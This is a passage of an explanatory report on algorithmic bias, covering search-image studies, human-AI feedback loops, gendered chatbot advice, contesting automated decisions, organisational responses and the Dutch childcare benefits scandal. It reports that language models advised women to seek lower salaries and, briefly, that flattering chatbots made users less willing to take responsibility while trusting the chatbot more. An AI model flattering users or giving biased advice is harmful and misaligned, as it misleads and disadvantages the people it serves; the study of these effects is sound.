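Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) was the first full account of this problem in search engines. It grew out of searches for "Black girls" that returned mostly pornography. Noble argues that people treat a search engine like a public library and assume that a highly ranked page is relevant or true. But Google is an advertising business, and its rankings reflect commercial interests, websites' efforts to rank higher and the habits of the majority. A minority group has little power over what others see when they search for its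 name. Noble therefore thinks that correcting offensive results one at a time is not enough, and calls for publicly funded alternatives.

Most of Noble's evidence is the search results themselves. The book's most alarming case of changed belief is Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015 and had written that a Google search about crime led him to racist websites. His account alone cannot show how search results affect ordinary users. Psychologists have since tested this by controlling what people see.

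### Pictures of people at work

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) first had assistants search Google Images for "person" in the local languages of 37 countries and count the men and women in the first 100 pictures. Three months later, the assistants did the same for 52 countries. Countries with more gender inequality tended to get more pictures of men. The correlation was 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second, so inequality accounted statistically for about a quarter of the variation. About 90% of the people pictured were men in Hungary and Turkey, half in Iceland and Finland, and 30% in Belgium.

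The researchers then showed 130 Americans mock pages of image results for four obscure jobs, such as peruker (a wigmaker). Some pages showed 90% men, and others showed equal numbers of men and women. Participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job, then hired either a male or a female applicant based on their photographs. They said a woman was more likely to do the job 31% of the time after seeing the mostly male pages and 58% of the time after seeing the balanced pages. They also hired the woman about 24 percentage points more often after seeing the balanced pages.

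These are large effects, but the balanced pages produced most of them. Participants had already assumed that a peruker was probably a man, and seeing 90% men did not significantly strengthen that assumption. In a follow-up with 137 people, pages with 70% women changed answers about three times as much as pages with 90% men. The experiments are better evidence that balanced pictures can weaken a stereotype than that skewed ones create it. It is also sensible for someone who has never heard of perukers to learn from the only pictures available, whereas most people already know more than that about doctors.

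Effects on beliefs about familiar jobs seem to be smaller. For *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had 423 Americans look up 22 occupations each, using either Google Images or Google News, while a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association), the average rating was 0.06 higher after image searches than in either of the other groups. Reading news text made no significant difference, which is plausible because text about a doctor can omit the doctor's sex, while a photograph usually shows it. The difference between images and text was much larger for some occupations. For example, the association of "model" with women was 0.32 after text searches and 0.62 after image searches. In an earlier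 experiment by Kay, described in *Representativeness and face-ism*, image results shifted people's estimates of the share of women and men in a job by about 7%.

Guilbeault and colleagues also used an implicit association test to look for a lasting effect. Three days later, people who had searched for images still linked men with science and women with the arts more strongly than the control group did. But psychologists dispute the reliability of such tests, and the difference between image and text searchers had not been significant even on the first day. The researchers treat these results as only suggestive.

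### Results that mirror the world

One objection is that a page of results is not biased if it shows the real proportions, and that people who learn from it become better informed. This is a reasonable standard, though a page that meets it can still help keep an unequal profession unequal. Pages for "person" with 90% men don't meet it, since about half of all people are women. Judging pages for occupations requires employment statistics, and Guilbeault and colleagues could match 685 occupations with American figures. On average across these occupations, Google's pictures slightly overrepresented men, who made up 57.5% of the people pictured and about 54% of workers.

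Age distortion is easier to demonstrate, because American census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos and found that women looked younger than men in every source. Among celebrities, whose real ages are public, women were 6.5 years younger than men in pictures on the film database IMDb and 5.35 years younger on Google. Celebrity pictures partly reflect whom the film industry employs, so the comparison by industry is better evidence. According to the census, women in sales are older than men in sales, but they looked younger in Google's pictures.

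The paper calls the age gap starkest in high-status occupations, although the gap's correlation with status was only 0.08. In an experiment with 459 people, looking up images of occupations strengthened participants' assumptions about the ages of women and men and affected their hiring preferences. ChatGPT's output reflected similar assumptions. According to Nature Asia, the researchers had it write about 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations, and it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. When evaluating the CVs, it rated older men more highly than women.

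### Learning an error from software

People can also pick up a bias by working alongside software. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces in each set were, on average, more happy or more sad. Half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified sets as sad 65% of the time.

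The network amplified the bias because the answers it was trained on were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias towards "sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it classified every set as sad. If a model can find no other pattern, it makes the fewest mistakes by always giving the more common answer. Records of human judgement, such as supervisors' ratings, are often inconsistent too, so a model trained on them could amplify a slight prejudice in the same way.

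Another 50 people then did the task with the network. They gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change their minds. Before working with the network, they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. The share of "sad" among their first answers, given before they saw the network's response to each set, rose to 56.3% on average and 61.4% in the last block. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no such change, partly because those answers were less biased. Telling participants that the network was another person also reduced how much of its bias they learned.

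In one experiment, 120 people judged the direction of moving dots, working with three algorithms in turn. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A biased one, which overstated movement to the right by about 25 points, shifted their estimates to the right by only 2 points. In a longer version with 50 other people, the shift averaged 5 points and grew with practice. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. People may therefore underestimate how much biased software affects them.

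Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the pictures showed White men, although only 44.3% of American financial managers are men of any race. In an experiment with 100 people, participants chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. Those who briefly looked at the generated pictures chose White men 32% of the time beforehand and 38% afterwards. The choices of a control group that looked at abstract patterns did not change significantly. Participants answered soon after seeing pictures they knew were meant to show financial managers, so some may have been repeating what they had seen rather than changing their minds.

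People can keep making a biased AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease by checking which of two colours was more common in a picture of tissue. A simulated AI was right on 50 of 60 samples but always wrong on one kind of sample. In an experiment with 199 people, those with the AI misjudged 35% of that kind. After it was switched off, they still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% for people who had never had it. Those who had used the AI also tended to extend its mistake to new samples with equal amounts of both colours.

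In a further experiment with 197 people, the error rate fell only from 37% with the AI to 33% after it was removed. Practising alone first did not protect participants, and 81% had noticed that the AI made mistakes. Vicente and Matute refer to long-term influence, but their participants completed the unassisted part in the same session. The task involved coloured cells rather than groups of people, so it shows that people can learn a systematic error, but not that they will adopt a prejudice.

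Warning people about AI errors makes them somewhat less likely to adopt those errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that people who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time copied and retained fewer of its errors than people who read that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, but people who received it still made more mistakes than people who worked without the AI. Vendors that advertise only their AI's accuracy rate may therefore make users less careful.

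### Advice that depends on who is asking

Chatbots can give women and men different answers to the same question. For *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent four language models 80,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer. The imaginary candidates differed only in their names and pronouns. Every model suggested higher salaries for men, by between $1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B) and $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The models also ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men, although the requests did not mention children or a partner. These differences largely matched what 500 Americans associated with caregivers and breadwinners.

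One of the four models, GPT-5.4-mini, had shown no significant gap by sex when Gao and colleagues asked it to choose candidates for interview. A model can evidently pass a test for bias in hiring and still advise women to ask for less pay. The lower target might realistically forecast what employers will offer a woman, but if she follows it, she may be paid less because she asked for less. Born and colleagues did not test whether users follow the advice, so the size of any harm is unknown.

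Users may also be more willing to consider stereotyped advice. In *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave 202 American students suggestions for a degree subject. Some used a system trained on people of their own sex, and others used one from which the researchers had removed gender associations. A suggestion scored 1 if the student would consider it, 0 if not, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Suggestions from the stereotyped system averaged 0.372, and those from the corrected one averaged 0.279. Students were least receptive to subjects they thought the other sex dominated.

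The researchers conclude that removing bias from software is not enough if its users are biased. Their experiment gives this only modest support. About 82% of the students had already chosen a subject. The researchers had also removed an adjustment for popularity from the corrected system alone, so it may have scored lower because it suggested less popular subjects. And, as the researchers acknowledge, a woman may avoid a male-dominated field because she expects discrimination there, rather than because she shares the stereotype.

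How much people like advice is a poor guide to its effects. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering chatbots made users less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel, but more trusting of the chatbot. The study suggests that current chatbots can influence how people judge their own conduct, though it did not concern stereotypes.

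### The loop between outputs and beliefs

Researchers often describe these effects as parts of a loop. An unequal society produces skewed data, and systems trained on that data produce skewed outputs. The outputs change what people believe, and people acting on those beliefs create new skewed data. The evidence differs from link to link.

| Link | Best evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality appears in search results | Pictures of a "person" in 37 and then 52 countries | Correlation |
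| Skewed data produce skewed outputs | A network trained on people's judgements of faces | Experiment |
| Skewed outputs change beliefs | Image searches, Stable Diffusion and the face task | Experiments, mostly within one session |
| Changed beliefs change behaviour | Imaginary hiring from photographs | Experiment, partly correlational |
| Changed behaviour becomes new data | None in these studies | Inference |

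The hiring evidence is partly correlational because Vlasceanu and Amodio controlled the pictures participants saw but not the beliefs they formed. About two-thirds of the effect on hiring was associated with a change in participants' idea of a typical worker, which suggests that the belief caused the choice but doesn't prove it.

Glickman and Sharot came closest to testing the whole feedback loop, from people to a network and back to people. A bias of 3 points towards "sad" in people's answers became 15 points in the network, and then about 6 points in the next group of people. One pass through the loop roughly doubled the bias, but they did not train a second network on that group's answers, so nobody knows whether another pass would have doubled it again. When people worked alone, their initial bias towards "sad" shrank with practice. Outside a laboratory, people also have colleagues, relatives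 and other sources of information, which could slow the loop or speed it up.

Police patrols produce crime records directly, so it is easy to see how biased inspection data can reinforce their own bias. Pictures would do so less directly. The most common sources of the Google images that Guilbeault and colleagues studied were personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock-photo sites. For biased pictures to reinforce themselves, people whose beliefs had shifted would have to publish different pictures, and search engines or image generators would have to pick them up. This is plausible, but none of these studies tracked that process. Delecourt was suitably cautious in telling Walsh that online distortions "could be widening gaps in the labor market".

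Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner point out in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) that studying such feedback may require many rounds of interaction or longer periods. Researchers could, for example, randomly give illustrators a skewed or a balanced image generator for several months, train new generators on the pictures each group published, and compare the results.

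## Do people judged by a system notice bias and contest it?

Suppose that Nadia, the rejected call-centre applicant, belongs to group B. The insurer's tool flagged half of that group and a fifth of group A. An even-handed tool that flagged 30% of each group would have had a 30% chance of rejecting her, so her rejection alone is weak evidence of bias. If ten applicants from group B shared their results and found five rejections, they still couldn't be sure, because the even-handed tool would reject at least five of them about 15% of the time. They would also need to know group A's rejection rate, and rejected applicants rarely meet the people who got interviews.

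*Everyday algorithm auditing* (Shen et al., 2021) mentions a rare case in which people judged by a system could compare their results. A technology entrepreneur noticed that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although she had the higher credit score and they filed joint tax returns. One couple's limits cannot show how the card treated women in general.

Applicants may not even know that software assessed them. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to tell resident candidates before using certain hiring tools, and to publish a bias audit. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had trouble identifying employers that didn't disclose their use of the tools, and that applicants were often unaware of them, according to a notice reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city had received only two complaints in two years, according to a vendor's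 summary, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. So few complaints are poor evidence that the tools worked well. City staff had found one compliance problem among 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The audits cover only race and sex, as *Null Compliance* (2024) points out, so Nadia, who is 52, could not use them to check for age bias.

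### What people consider fair

*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) applies to software three kinds of justice that workplace researchers distinguish. Distributive justice means that the outcome is fair, procedural justice that the organisation reached it fairly, and interactional justice that it treated the people involved properly. Nadia could get an interview through an arbitrary process, or a considerate letter about a rejection she did not deserve. She cannot see which applicants get interviews, so she has to judge mainly by the procedure and the letter.

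*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, nearly all from Western democracies. Fourteen compared people's views of human and algorithmic decisions, and the results conflict. In one survey, 54% of respondents expected artificial intelligence to decide more fairly, while 33% expected a human to. People also rated algorithms as fairer for university admissions, but in several studies of hiring and criminal justice they rated humans as fairer, mainly because they thought algorithms ignored context.

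The type of task explains some of the disagreement. One study found that people preferred algorithms for simple decisions, where they saw humans as subjective, and humans for complex ones. But in another, people rated algorithms as fairer for high-impact decisions in health and justice. Ratings also depend on who would otherwise decide. In a study of policing, Black respondents rated automated decisions as fairer only when the human decision-makers included too few Black people.

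Newer research on hiring has produced mixed findings. Kaya and Bogers cite a study that found applicants tended to see AI screening of CVs as less fair than human screening. In a small study, *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), job seekers rated an AI system that explained its decisions as fairer than their past experiences of hiring, and many worried more about biased recruiters than about biased software. That comparison favours the software because job seekers were comparing a helpful new system with their memories of employers who may have explained nothing.

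People's perception of bias is also an unreliable sign of actual bias. In *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026), 215 people had a simulated job interview with a lifelike avatar, and all received the same scripted rejection. Those whose avatar was of a different race perceived more ethnic bias, although race had no effect on the decision. People who shared only their race or only their sex with the avatar thought the process less fair than people who shared both or neither. An employer could therefore improve its fairness ratings by changing the avatar's face without fixing a biased model.

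### Anger at a machine

When people do learn of discrimination, they may be less angry if software was responsible than if a person was. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments. In one, 770 Americans read that a technology company hired almost no women because an early screening stage gave women lower ratings. Half read that an algorithm had done the screening, and half that a personnel specialist had. Outrage at the discrimination averaged 61.1 out of 100 in the algorithm group and 73.4 in the specialist group.

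Bigman and colleagues think discrimination by an algorithm causes less outrage because people are less inclined to believe that a machine acts out of prejudice. Participants rated the algorithm as less prejudiced than the human specialist, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage. In another experiment, participants who read that the algorithm's programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly were as outraged as those who read about a human discriminator. But describing an algorithm as humanlike made people think it was more prejudiced without making them angrier overall, so perceived motive cannot be the whole explanation.

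Outrage can move people to punish a company or organise against it, so employers that discriminate through software might face less pressure to stop if this provokes less outrage. In the last experiment, 225 men judged whether a company was liable for intentional discrimination. Their average rating was 49 out of 100 if an algorithm had screened the applicants and 67 if a person had. The evidence that people are less angry at the company itself is weaker. In a different experiment, participants disliked a company's use of an algorithm even before they learned of the discrimination, and afterwards they were about as angry at that company as at one that had used a person.

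Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) reported the opposite result about motive in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, based on four studies with 1,252 people. They do not explain the conflict in their conference abstract, so it is too early to treat lower outrage as a general rule.

Invented scenarios like these cannot show how people respond to real refusals. Bigman and colleagues told participants that the company had discriminated, which Nadia cannot find out. The participants had not lost a job, and they risked nothing by saying they were angry. People in the affected group may also react differently from others. In a British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women, but the reduction among women was smaller and of borderline statistical significance.

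### Staying away and adapting

Some people avoid systems they distrust. Lau and colleagues cite an experiment in which learning that an algorithm was biased by gender deterred qualified women from applying. This can make an employer's selection rates misleading, because they count only the people who applied. Starke and colleagues review a study of university admissions in which students who thought the procedure unfair were more willing to leave the university. Students who thought either the procedure or the outcomes unfair were more willing to protest. The study recorded only stated intentions and did not follow students to see who left.

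Others adapt to the system. In a survey of executives in three countries, 88% agreed that qualified candidates lose out because their CVs do not exactly match the job description. An applicant who knows this can copy the advert's wording. That may get that applicant an interview, but the rule still applies to everyone who does not know to do this. On the video app TikTok, users who believed that its recommendations suppressed posts by people of colour and LGBTQ+ people worked together to promote those posts.

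### Testing a system together

Shen and colleagues call it "everyday algorithm auditing" when ordinary users detect and investigate harmful behaviour in systems they already use. In their best example, from September 2020, a Twitter user posted a screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague. Twitter's software cropped the preview so that it showed only the user, who had lighter skin. He swapped the two sides of the picture and posted it again, but the preview still showed only him.

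Other users joined in. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might explain the result, so a user swapped it with Obama's blue one, and McConnell appeared again. People then tested background colours, contrast, cartoon characters and dogs. The press reported the story, and Twitter announced that it would rely less on machine learning for cropping and give users more control.

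These tests worked because anyone could repeat them in minutes and everyone could see the results. The results were not a representative sample, since users presumably shared striking failures more than dull successes. They are therefore better evidence that there was a problem than of its size. Public attention did not depend on the strength of the evidence. In 2019 a user had pointed out that the same software cropped the heads off two women but not off the two men beside them, and hardly anyone joined in. Users of the hotel site Booking.com showed that its lowest rating was 2.5 out of 10, but this had little effect. Business owners never proved their suspicion that the review site Yelp punished firms that did not advertise, yet the suspicion led to many lawsuits, all unsuccessful.

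Job applicants cannot easily run such tests. Nadia would have to send the insurer several versions of her application, and a two-line rejection would not show her the score. The plaintiffs suing Workday, a maker of hiring software, could at least point to rejections from many employers.

### Which safeguards applicants want

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two imaginary hiring systems, eight times each. They varied the systems' features at random to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a system.

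| Feature | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
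| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

People did not value appeals more in systems that made more mistakes, which suggests that they partly value being able to appeal for its own sake, rather than only as a way to correct mistakes. Alternatively, they may not have been able to judge how useful an appeal would be, because the descriptions left out how often appeals succeeded.

These preferences are a poor guide to catching bias. Job seekers cared least about the audit, the only feature designed to compare groups. They also strongly valued having a human make the decision after AI screening, even though that person never considers the applicants the software rejected.

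### Explanations and appeals

An explanation can help someone get a better result next time without helping them overturn the last one. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, where a person accepts the decision as correct and tries to change the outcome, from contestability, where the person thinks the decision was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. For Nadia, this could include how distance affected her score and how uncertain the model was about her. If her 0.46 was very uncertain, she could argue that it was too weak a basis for rejection.

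Starke and colleagues describe a study in which explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that a distribution was unequal. Those explanations succeeded because they informed people, so organisations should not judge explanations by whether they make people feel better.

Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among the disputes that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93%) when they had at least partial access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of 11 (9%) when they had none. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reached court. The coding may widen it further. Stewart coded every case alone and counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, which is easier in a strong case. The figures also exclude people who never brought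 a claim.

Stewart proposes letting people rerun a decision with altered inputs, without seeing inside the model. Nadia could then enter her new address and see how her score changes. But the tool has no entry for ethnicity, so she could not test directly whether it disadvantaged her group. She would still need other people's results to do that.

The largest official figures on appeals come from social media. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Appeals can evidently correct many decisions when appealing takes little effort. The figures do not measure how often platforms are wrong overall, because people choose which decisions to appeal.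 They also do not separate automated decisions from human ones or count cases of bias.

Few users go on to take their dispute to an independent body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, complains that platforms do too little to tell users they have this right. It also needs the platforms' cooperation to review cases. It explained in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, published by Tech Policy Press, that by the end of March 2026 it had been able to examine the relevant content in fewer than 150 disputes over suspended accounts.

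Contesting a decision offline can take years, and the people with most at stake may be least able to wait. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) collects disputes over particular systems. Protesters got Stanford's vaccine-distribution algorithm dropped within a year. A dispute over an algorithm that Arkansas used for home care took seven years, one over the Dutch benefits system that falsely accused families took eight, and one with Idaho's health department has gone on for more than 14. In most of these cases, the people affected had help from an organisation or acted as a group. Someone who is ill, short of money and unaware that others have the same problem will find it hard to get that help or form a group.

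### Who chooses what to measure

Organisations could relieve individuals of some of this work by monitoring the problems that affected people care about. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues tried to develop measures for this kind of monitoring with Kiva, a non-profit whose website recommends small borrowers to potential lenders. In workshops between December 2024 and June 2025, nine employees discussed what fair recommendations would require and helped choose indicators for a planned dashboard. The researchers considered how Kiva makes its decisions and represents borrowers, as well as how loans are distributed.

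Including the employees made sense because they knew the trade-offs and will have to act on the results. But no borrowers took part, and a borrower might spot a humiliating profile or a confusing refusal that staff no longer notice. Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients about its welfare model, but went ahead with the pilot after they asked it to stop.

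## Do organisations act on the bias they find?

A dashboard like the one Kiva planned can show employees a problem, but somebody still has to spend money or delay a product to fix it. Amsterdam ended its welfare pilot when the results turned out to be biased. Outsiders rarely see such decisions being made, so most of the evidence comes from interviews with the people who build and manage these systems.

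### What developers reported

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies, followed by a survey of 267 people who worked on machine-learning products. Of the survey respondents who answered the question, 49% said their team had found possible unfairness in its products. Most of the others suspected problems that nobody had detected.

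Based on the survey's percentages, about 82 respondents worked on teams that had found a problem, and about 56 of those teams, or two-thirds, had tried to fix one. That share includes attempts whether or not they worked, and people who care about fairness were probably more likely to answer the survey. The usual remedy was to collect more training data. Of all respondents, 36% said their team did not prioritise fairness at all.

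Some attempts to correct bias ran into practical difficulties. Customers complained that one company's image-captioning software kept misidentifying famous people from certain countries. A developer explained that adding more pictures of them was hard because nobody on the team would have recognised, say, a celebrity from Taiwan. Teams also tended to hear about problems late, from customers or the press, and one engineer said that you release the model and find out "if someone raises hell online".

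Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure. Staff learned to use this pressure, for example by asking in meetings what would happen if the news outlet ProPublica found out. Eleven of the 26 volunteered to work on fairness on top of their official jobs. In several cases, managers created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models close to release.

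Both studies predate today's language models, but newer interviews contain many of the same complaints. For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed about ten practitioners (the dissertation's totals vary slightly). One said that "even when we see the bias, it is not always actionable", because the team still has to deliver the product. Another described a team that had successfully built ethics checks into its short development cycles, so deadlines do not always prevent such checks. The sample is too small to show how common either experience is.

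### Why a known problem stays unfixed

Most of these studies mention speed. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said their employers mostly judged them on work that brought in revenue, and preventing a scandal brings in none. Short development cycles also favoured whatever was easy to measure quickly.

Government projects also face deadlines. *Investigating algorithmic bias mitigation in the public sector* (Beresford, 2023) studied AuroraAI, a Finnish Ministry of Finance project to recommend services to people going through events such as a divorce. One adviser eventually persuaded the project's leaders to set up an ethics committee, but they had already fixed the main goals and chosen the technology. The adviser asked, "Why are we here?" A senior manager wanted the committee to be constructive and not "like a rock in the shoe".

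It can also be unclear who is responsible for a problem. One of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said that raising something so new led to the question "Whose job is this?" Beresford found a similar problem at the UK Department for Work and Pensions, which in 2020 was testing whether some jobseekers could report online instead of meeting an adviser. One team designed the trial and another built its data system. Each took care not to intrude on the other's expertise, so the data scientists left the ethics application to the policy analysts, and some were not sure they had seen its early documents. The staff described no consultation with claimants.

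The data scientists did run a fairness check, comparing how often the department stopped benefit payments as a penalty in the online group and in the ordinary one. They had to because the Treasury worried the online service would be too lenient. Equal penalty rates could reassure the Treasury without showing whether the penalties were fair. The department cancelled the trial when the pandemic began, so the case is evidence about working habits, not about harm to claimants.

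Teams often lack the data they need to look for bias. Companies that make software for American schools usually cannot collect individual pupils' race or sex. A hiring company that Holstein and colleagues studied built a tool to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, then decided it was too unreliable to use. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), one participant complained of seeing only about 40% of the data from organisations such as banks. AuroraAI's ethics committee wanted the system to avoid recommending unsuitable services to disabled people, but also to store nothing that could reveal a disability. A data engineer on the project could not see how the system could do both.

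Some organisations may prefer not to know whether their decisions are biased. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how American lenders test for discrimination. One lawyer said that a firm may increase its legal risk by testing when the law does not require it. A firm that has measured a gap and not acted on it can no longer say it did not know, and has to explain why it did nothing.

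Lenders have a related fear that information about race will end up in a model. Many therefore let only a separate testing team see data on race, and some also hide the test results from the people who build the model. One engineer described builders who were told to change a model but could not see the analysis, so they did not know what to change. Several people quit out of frustration with this.

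Even when testers find a fairer model, they usually cannot insist on it. At the lenders, fairness staff advise, and an executive may decide that the fairer model costs too much and accept the legal risk of keeping the old one. Some firms refuse to give up any performance. One outside specialist described modellers who, if their own model scored 0.50 on a measure of how well it separates defaulters from other borrowers, would reject an alternative that scored 0.49, which is 2% lower. Yet the specialist pointed out that firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or even 5% before they retrain it.

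Participants at a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues proposed a veto for people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members. This would deal with executives who overrule the fairness team. It would help less where employees are afraid to use it, so the participants also wanted protection for whistleblowers.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority had most of these problems at once, and it kept harming families for years after people had warned it. It pays parents an allowance towards childcare and recovers any money they should not have received. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave higher risk scores to applicants who were not Dutch citizens. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications but could not see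 why the model had picked them. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

The model influenced whom officials investigated, but much of the harm came from a repayment rule. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs had to repay the whole year's allowance. If a parent had received €10,000 and could not document a payment of €200, the authority could demand all €10,000. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. An unbiased model would have changed the mix of parents who received these ruinous bills, but not the amounts. The authority also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders and refused them a payment plan. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

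The authority had plenty of warning. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised its harsh treatment of 232 families in a single fraud investigation and called for compensation. That year Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's own lawyers, also advised it that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Managers set the memo aside, and it became public only in 2020. (Palmen became the junior minister responsible for the compensation scheme in December 2024.)

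A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month, although Rutte later returned as prime minister.

Officials at first thought about 26,000 parents had suffered. Nearly 70,000 people applied for compensation, and by 2025 the government had recognised around 40,000 of them as victims, who each receive at least €30,000. Many were still waiting for a decision on their further losses.

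Nobody knows how many of these families the model singled out. Some got into trouble before 2013, and others because investigators suspected their childcare agency. The scandal is therefore stronger evidence about how an organisation treats complaints than about what a biased model does by itself. Removing nationality from the model would have taken fairly little work, whereas changing the repayment rule would have meant giving up money and admitting many past mistakes.

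### What outside pressure achieves

Publicity worked much faster on a fault that was easy to measure. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, and named three companies whose products did badly on women with darker skin. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two more companies.

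| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All five products made errors on fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men, so the three named companies had greatly reduced the gap. Being named may not explain the improvement, because nobody had previously tested the other two companies, Amazon and Kairos, which may also have improved from an even worse start. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so they could have tuned their products to them. The audit still seems to have been effective, probably because customers could compare the companies and because each company could fix its product without changing its business.

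New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring tools. For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool.

It is hard to tell why the other 373 employers posted no audit. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might have decided that its recruiters' judgement counts for more than the score, or might be breaking the law. The insurer that rejected Nadia could argue that its tool is exempt because a recruiter may overrule the red mark. An employer that disliked its audit results would have a strong reason to make the same argument, since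 publishing them could attract a lawsuit. The law also does not require anyone to stop using a tool that does badly in its audit.

The city has done little to resolve this. The state comptroller's December 2025 audit found that the responsible agency relied mainly on complaints, and that the city's telephone helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. That may help explain why the agency received so few complaints.

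Regulators who inspect without waiting for complaints seem to have more influence. American financial regulators can send examiners into a bank whether or not they suspect discrimination. Everyone Black and colleagues interviewed from lenders covered by these laws described a dedicated fair-lending team, and several said they worried more about the next examination than about lawsuits. One participant who knew the insurance industry had seen no regular bias testing there, and thought insurers would start only if the law required it.

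Examinations have made testing common but not thorough. The most common way to look for a fairer model is to remove one input at a time and retrain, which several interviewees considered useless for complex models. A few described firms that build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best. At the other extreme, one bank often skips statistical tests for models that use ordinary credit data, because its staff are not sure what they would change. Another treats a model as low-risk if its predicted default rates for Black and White borrowers match the rates in past data, a check that cannot reveal whether those past rates reflect unequal treatment.

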